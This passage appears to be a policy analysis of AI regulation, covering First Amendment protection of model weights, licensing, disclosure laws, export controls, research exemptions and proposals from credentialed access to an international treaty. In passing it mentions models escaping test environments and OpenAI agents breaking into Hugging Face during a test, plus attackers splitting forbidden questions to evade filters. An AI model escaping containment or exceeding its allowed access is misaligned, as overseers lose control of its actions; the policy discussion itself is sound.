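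Rozenshtein acknowledges a gap in his own position. The government cannot ban a video game merely because it reaches players as object code, and a ban on weights could likewise violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He thinks this matters little while most people use models through a company's service. It would matter more to someone who cannot send confidential data to that service. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, centres the case for protection on users, arguing that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. He also treats a developer's choice of training data, alignment goals and guardrails as editorial decisions.

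Whether a government may restrict a model depends largely on its reason for doing so. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, separates laws that target a viewpoint, laws that target a subject without taking sides, and laws that ignore content. A ban on models that criticise the president would be very hard to defend even if weights are not speech, because it would restrict what users may read. A ban on releasing a model that had carried out real cyberattacks in tests would be much easier to defend. Paradis would still apply strict scrutiny to it, but he notes that laws protecting national security sometimes survive.

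The two sides differ most over rules based on the scale of training. Rozenshtein would see no general speech problem with a threshold such as 10^26 training operations. Paradis would require the rule to be narrowly tailored, and a threshold could fail that test because the number of operations is only a rough measure of danger.

The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Mark and Scher agree with Rozenshtein about model weights but advise lawmakers to write rules as if courts will give AI strong protection.

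### Licences to train and release models

A law could require developers to obtain a licence before they train or release a powerful model. If weights are speech, a licence to release them is a prior restraint, but of a kind that courts sometimes allow. In the 1960s, when some states still licensed films, the Supreme Court insisted on procedures to keep the licensing office from becoming a censor. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that an AI licence would need:

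1. clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
2. a prompt decision;
3. access to a court;
4. a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

The level of scrutiny may also depend on which tests a model must pass to be licensed. A test of whether a model tries to escape from its restricted environment concerns conduct, so it might face only intermediate scrutiny. A judge could apply strict scrutiny to a test of whether the model will explain how to make a biological weapon, because that test examines text.

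Mark and Scher think the government could still win, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). There the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was near. The precedent is less helpful than they suggest, because the Court was dealing with help given directly to known terrorist groups and stressed that people remained free to speak independently. A developer that publishes weights offers them to everyone and may never deal with a terrorist.

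Requiring a licence to train a model restricts speech less directly than requiring one to release it, because training alone communicates nothing to anyone. Under Barthold's theory, the developer's choice of data and goals would still be protected. A training licence would therefore be safest from legal challenge if it depended on the amount of computing power and the security of the data centre, and not on those choices.

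Limits on agencies' authority may be a bigger obstacle than speech law. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to show clear authority from Congress before they regulate questions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find no existing statute that lets an agency license frontier models in general. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to require reports on large models, exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence.

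Even with a new statute, the agency would still have to write the rules. The White House can review a major draft for up to 90 days, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. At the upper limits, these steps take 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so a rule written around one closed model could arrive after an open model had matched it. Congress could avoid this by exempting the agency from some of the steps.

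In 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model without any such procedure, and later lifted them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that Anthropic had to negotiate in private, that the government relied on verbal evidence, and that the public learned of the claims against the model only from the press. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, called the result a de facto licensing system. The Center would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The two groups usually disagree about regulation, which makes their shared complaint about procedure more persuasive.

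In October 2026, Vagle (2026) argued in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though he accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech. If Congress adopted safeguards like the four above, the system would be more likely to survive whether or not the courts ruled that weights are speech, and the safeguards would protect developers from arbitrary refusals in the meantime.

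The drawback is that officials would have to prove quickly that a model is dangerous, when the developer has most of the evidence. They would need the power to demand test results, and companies can challenge that power under the First Amendment too.

### Laws that force companies to speak

The right to speak includes a right not to speak. When a state orders a company to publish information about its products, the company can argue that the state is compelling its speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts may apply:

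| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

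Most disclosure laws survive the third test and few survive the first, so the choice of test often decides the case.

California's AB 2013 has become the test case for AI. It requires developers to post a general summary of their training data, including its sources, approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's xAI, which shared the lowest score in the 2025 transparency index, sued as the law took effect in January 2026. On March 4 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues.

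Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. But he chose the *Central Hudson* test over the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He thought it too early to say whether California had asked for more than it needed, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". As of June 22, 2026, the law was in force and xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit.

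Earlier rulings by that court give xAI some hope. It blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they handle subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked one that made online services assess the risks their products pose to children, because companies would have had to give opinions on what content is harmful. But it allowed a city to require a warning about radiation from mobile phones. In other cases, courts have struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk.

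That last line of cases could be a serious problem for AI safety law, because experts disagree about catastrophic risk at least as much as they do about a weedkiller. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts connected to a product rather than judgements. By that standard, a duty to report that a model broke out of a test environment is fairly safe, while a duty to publish an estimate of how likely the model is to cause a disaster is more open to legal challenge. California's SB 53 has elements of both. The state's legal position is stronger because developers write their own safety frameworks and so do not have to adopt the government's view of the danger.

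A broad reading of the First Amendment would protect researchers who want to publish a model and companies that want to keep their training data secret. Regulators could lose both the power to stop a release and some of the information they need to judge it.

### Fundamental research and export controls

Export law also protects open science. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning from research at American universities. President Reagan settled the policy in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which is still in effect. It protects fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", but not proprietary research or product development.

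Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work rather than create a vague category of unclassified but restricted research. The directive makes an exception for restrictions in statutes, so Congress can override it. A later president can also replace it.

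The Commerce Department's export rules contain a similar but broader exemption. They do not apply to technology or software that results from fundamental research and is intended for publication by the researchers, even if a company paid for the work. The exemption also matters inside the United States, where explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or security reasons, but they can let a sponsor briefly review the work to protect a patent.

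Published material is also generally free of export control. The Commerce Department kept to this principle in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created the first control on model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and officials would have refused licences for most destinations by default. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, as well as closed weights trained with less computation than the open model that used the most.

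Oddly, the exemption meant that a developer needed permission to send a powerful model to one trusted foreign partner, but not to release it to the whole world. This had some logic, because controlling a closed model is pointless once an equally powerful one is public. But the rule would have protected dangerous weights only as long as every capable developer had its own reasons to keep them closed.

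The control on model weights never took effect in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and a new rule formally removed the control on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the new rule removed a provision that had extended American control to some weights trained abroad. The official text refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" model weights. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule already applies.

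The new rule controls computing power instead. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies remote access above a certain limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Controlling chips raises fewer speech problems than controlling weights, and customs officers can inspect a chip. The rule does not restrict models that are already published. The government still has other powers after removing the control on weights, since it restricted Fable while it was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

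### Exemptions in Europe and China

European law protects research more directly than American law does. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom shall be respected. The article covers doing research as well as publishing it, while American courts have mostly dealt with publication. In 2020 the EU's highest court relied partly on Article 13 when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven the Central European University out of Budapest.

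The EU may limit the European right by law if the limit serves a recognised public interest, is proportionate, and leaves the core of the right intact. European judges would therefore weigh a ban on publishing a dangerous AI method against its benefits, rather than starting with a strong presumption against any prior restraint, as American judges do.

The EU AI Act contains two research exemptions. The first covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. A university that builds a model to study deception can use the first exemption, but a company that sells access to the same model cannot, even if many of its customers are scientists.

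The second exemption matters more to frontier developers because it lets them experiment without meeting the act's product rules. It also leaves a gap in the act's coverage of models that a company uses only internally, because legislators wrote the act mainly for products on the market.

Open models get a separate and smaller exemption. Their developers do not have to prepare the technical documents that other providers must keep for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption requires an open licence, so a developer that forbids commercial use does not qualify.

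This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Open-weight developers of these models have the same duties as any other provider. The act does not forbid them to publish the weights, but they cannot repair downloaded copies, so they have to deal with the risks before release.

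European export rules give scientists narrower exemptions than American ones do. The European rules exempt basic scientific research, which they define as work aimed mainly at new knowledge and not at a practical goal. Much AI research would not meet that definition. The Dutch courts never reached a final decision on whether Ron Fouchier's bird flu experiments met it.

China's constitution also mentions freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it. China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public. Paradis describes rules that forbid outputs damaging to the national image and require AI to follow "socialist core values". The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt universities, companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. In October 2026, China consulted on draft rules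 for models above certain thresholds. The effect on companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba will depend largely on whether uploading weights counts as supplying a model, because they cannot choose who downloads them.

### Who gains when a company's work counts as research

Universities gain most from the American export exemption because they routinely publish their research and many of their students and staff are foreign. Without the exemption, a professor might need a licence to supervise a foreign doctoral student.

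Companies also benefit from the American exemption for fundamental research, but only for work they are willing to publish. If DeepMind holds back a paper to protect its lead over competitors, it cannot easily claim that the work is fundamental research. Officials can check whether a company published its results, which makes the exemption hard to abuse. The condition also gives companies an incentive to publish results whether or not they are safe to publish.

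The European exemption for work before a product launch has no such condition. A frontier developer can use it and keep everything secret, so the public gets neither regulatory oversight nor the knowledge that open science provides. The exemption most benefits the companies with the most computing power, because they can do the most before they have anything to sell. A small company that needs revenue has to enter the market sooner, which brings it under the rules.

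A company may also call the same model research when it wants an exemption, a trade secret when a state asks about the training data, and protected speech when an agency wants to stop its release. Each claim may be correct under the relevant law, because the laws define these terms for different purposes.

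## Proposals for restricting part of AI research

Suppose a university group with eight advanced chips finds a training method that cuts the computing needed for dangerous hacking and biological skills to a tenth. A model that used to take 5 × 10^26 operations to train would take 5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold of California's SB 53, and it would be just as dangerous. In the United States, the group could post its paper online the same day. Proposals for handling such a discovery range from regulating only its use to an international ban on looking for it.

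### Regulating uses and leaving research free

*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) favors applying existing laws to AI applications in each industry. For example, medical regulators would judge a diagnostic tool, and courts would deal with fraud. Researchers would bear no new costs. Companies would have a reason to avoid selling harmful applications, but developers could keep racing to train stronger models.

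Under this approach the university group would publish the method. Attackers could use it, but so could hospitals, small companies and other universities, some of which might then be able to do safety research that only frontier developers can do now. Officials would not have to guess which of these uses will matter most.

Thomas objects that a court can assess an irreversible harm only when it is too late to prevent it. Lorica, who considers an AI catastrophe unlikely, does not answer this directly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied more fully in 2025, arguing that governments should make society more resilient because controls on the spread of AI are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies. On this view, governments can act before a disaster without restricting research, for instance by requiring companies to screen DNA orders and paying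 for faster repair of software flaws.

The reply is strongest when an attacker has to pass a checkpoint, such as a DNA supplier. It is weaker when the defences are not ready, as may still be true of DNA screening. It also doesn't address accidents inside a laboratory. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test, so a law on commercial applications would not have covered them. Lorica himself goes beyond regulating uses by supporting security requirements for training and better access for outside evaluators.

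### Review by conferences and journals

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried a mild form of review in 2020. It required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harm, although they could write that the question did not apply. Reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, and the organisers could reject it. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist that includes a question about harm to society. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why, and that answer alone is not a reason for rejection.

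A checklist takes researchers little time to complete. But the conference's ethical review deals largely with problems such as privacy, consent and biased data. A reviewer who can recognise those problems may not know whether a training method would help someone build a weapon.

Even if the university group described the danger honestly on the checklist, the method would probably still spread. NeurIPS lets authors post drafts online before review, so the paper might already be public. Conferences could refuse papers that authors had posted early, but some authors would rather skip the conference. A university or funder could intervene before the experiments begin.

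Conference review changes researchers' incentives because they need publications for their careers. It has almost no effect on a company that keeps a method secret and uses it in a product.

### Access for verified users

The developer of a closed model can restrict the model's answers without restricting the publication of papers. But the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks it. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might both want to know which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes that developers refuse such questions by default but answer them for users with suitable credentials.

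Developers would decide, with help from experts, which credentials each kind of knowledge requires. In Wybitul's biology example, anyone could ask about basic facts, questions about gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. Attackers can now split a forbidden question into several that look innocent, but under this system they would also need a certificate.

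An identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even if every question about pathogens required verification, only 0.85% of queries would be affected, while one existing safety filter wrongly refuses about 0.5%. The burden would fall mostly on biologists, who ask most of these questions. Scientists in countries without a recognised certificate could lose access, and a developer that links names to questions could monitor its users. Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who cannot get a certificate, and logging methods that protect privacy.

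Unlike most restrictions, this one could increase a developer's revenue, because the developer could sell professionals answers that it now blocks. But the proposal is still theoretical, and a developer under pressure to grow might accept weak credentials. The proposal would do little to restrict the university group's method, because once the paper was public, anyone with enough chips could train a model that doesn't check credentials.

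### Tiered access to weights and biological data

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) applies a similar idea to open-weight models. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights.

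Government institutes such as Britain's AISI would develop the thresholds and tests, and developers would apply them. Özcan and colleagues want common standards because one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. DeepSeek has since adopted release levels, but it sets them and judges its models itself.

Model weights can leak even if only approved researchers may download them. Meta released its LLaMA weights this way in February 2023, and somebody posted them online within about two weeks. A sandbox is safer, but it would have to let researchers alter the model, since some safety work requires that. Someone would also have to pay for the computing and the staff who check applications.

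The scheme would also affect commercial incentives. Özcan and colleagues point out that companies may give models away to encourage adoption and increase demand for their other products. A company that limits downloads loses part of this advantage to any rival that does not. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

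Biosecurity researchers proposed graded access to biological data in 2026, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most data would stay open, but scientists would need approval to use the small part most useful for training a model to design dangerous pathogens, such as measurements of how mutations change a virus's ability to spread. As precedents for vetting users, Özcan and colleagues cite dbGaP and the UK Biobank, two biomedical collections that restrict access to protect their data from leaks and misuse.

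Researchers would have to apply for access and wait for approval, and those at small institutions might struggle to meet the security rules. Companies that train biological models would lose some free data, but rich companies could pay for their own experiments. The scheme would work best for new data, because nobody can recall copies that are already public.

Tiered access to model weights would let the university group publish its method while sharing the trained model only with vetted colleagues. That would delay people who cannot train a model themselves, but not a company or state that can. Tiered access to data would help even after the paper was published, because a cheaper training method is less useful to someone who lacks the measurements to train on, and laboratory measurements are harder to reproduce than an idea. Restricting data would not make hacking models safer, because people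 can learn to hack from ordinary computer code, which is widely available.

### An industry body under government supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm has to join, and industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes binding rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees and can overrule it.

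Thomas wants Congress to create a similar body for AI. Developers above set levels of computing, revenue or research spending would have to join. Each would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and a new federal agency would have the final say. In one of his examples, a developer whose model scores above a limit on a test of biological risk must run further tests, and the body can suspend the model if the developer releases it without them. Small changes to the tests could take effect at once, though the agency could suspend them, and larger changes would take months.

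In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers at first voluntarily submit models to a testing body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Amodei prefers a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

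Compulsory membership would change commercial incentives directly, because a developer that tested its model for longer would no longer lose customers to a competitor that skipped the tests. It would affect academic researchers little, since Hassabis exempts models below the frontier. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Closing the American market to those developers would not stop people from downloading their models' weights.

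The main objection is that members would capture the body. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the body to credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after issuers of securities had paid for their own ratings. Even a majority of public directors may drift towards the industry's view as their own interests change. The article therefore proposes that only money from outside the industry should pay for defining "safe", while companies fund shared testing tools. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts self-regulation as part of a larger system but never as a substitute for public rules.

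Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would have to hear outsiders in public. He acknowledges that finance has had scandals under this model. After a 1994 scandal, the SEC required more varied boards with seats reserved for the public. An AI body might have only a dozen members, which would give each more power but make them easier to watch. He is less worried that members would write rules to keep out small rivals, because training a frontier model already costs billions.

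The university group's discovery undermines that last argument. If training became ten times cheaper, new companies could enter the market, and the cost of complying with the rules might become a real barrier. Established members would then have a commercial reason to call the method dangerous, and they might be right. An independent board would need its own experts to assess whether the method was dangerous.

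Hassabis would define frontier models by their test results, so a dangerous model would be reviewed even if it was cheap to train. Because the body would review models rather than papers, it could act when a member adopted the method, but the university group would remain free to publish.

*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a body of this kind in July. An executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a report by The Information that, by September, the three companies planned to launch a standards body without government oversight. The body's enforcement powers were still undefined.

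Such a body would lack the federal supervision that Thomas's reply to the capture objection depends on. It might also break competition law. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reports that the companies would need a statute to avoid accusations of forming a cartel. In the meantime, the companies that signed the White House accord would choose their own external auditors, which they have agreed to hire by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

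### Bans on superintelligence and self-improving AI

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely. Other proposals would ban or pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors.

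Bans on superintelligence and self-improving AI target commercial ambitions more than ordinary science, since few universities could build such systems. But it is hard to define what the bans would prohibit. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so an inspector could not recognise one halfway through its training. Lorica asks whether a ban on self-improvement would cover a programmer who uses a coding agent to improve a training system, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Developers already do much of this, so a definition broad enough to cover the important steps would also prohibit everyday engineering.

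Lorica finds it more practical to require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build new ones. This rule would regulate a clearly defined act, though someone would still have to decide what counts as passing the evaluation. It would not apply to the university group, whose members found the method themselves.

### A treaty that restricts research on algorithms

An enforceable ban needs something that inspectors can count or check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limits on both computing and research in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Their draft agreement would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition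 of states and govern it through an executive council, which other powerful states might join.

The draft divides new training runs by size:

- Runs below 10^22 operations need no approval.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring.
- Runs above 10^24 are prohibited.

The proposed upper limit on training computation is a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, would have exceeded it. People could continue to use existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

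Limits on computing would weaken as researchers found more efficient methods. With the university group's discovery, a legal training run just below 10^24 operations could match one that used to take almost 10^25, which is more than twice the computing used to train R1. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

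The group's project would almost certainly be illegal. An earlier version of the treaty, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, restricts improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Read literally, that could include a way to make an existing chatbot cheaper to run. The November 2025 draft adds a list of permitted work, which officials would update. Scientists would then know that some projects were allowed, but they might have to wait for permission to try anything new. A member of the same team acknowledges in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that benign and dangerous AI work can be hard to tell apart.

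Detecting forbidden research is harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and the treaty would allow people to own such a cluster without monitoring.

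Still, inspectors would have other ways to find violations. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wanted to confirm its method would need more chips, which would make it easier to detect. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. His 28 possible measures include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors, automated checks of a company's code, and reviews of research plans and of papers before publication. These could stop an open university group but would work less well against a secret state project. They would also become less useful if AI systems did most of the research, since copying a system is far easier than training a scientist.

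The burden on researchers could be severe. Scher suggests that violators might go to prison, and guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. He does not estimate how much permitted research would also stop, but scientists who study the safety or efficiency of models use many of the same methods as restricted research and might abandon their projects out of caution. In the United States, a ban on publication could also be challenged under the First Amendment.

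The agreement would change commercial incentives more than any other proposal, because no company could legally profit from being first to train a larger model. Scher and colleagues concede that it would hurt industry and financial markets, give up useful AI capabilities and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% risk of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or that safety research needs more capable models, could reasonably reject the agreement.

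Countries would also be tempted to cheat on the agreement, since one that continued in secret could gain a lead while the others paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The coalition would sanction violators and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

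A strict ban could also discourage honesty. A group doing permitted research might find the cheaper training method by accident and hide it, for fear of prosecution, from the authorities who most needed to know. The agreement would need to let scientists report accidental findings in confidence and without punishment.
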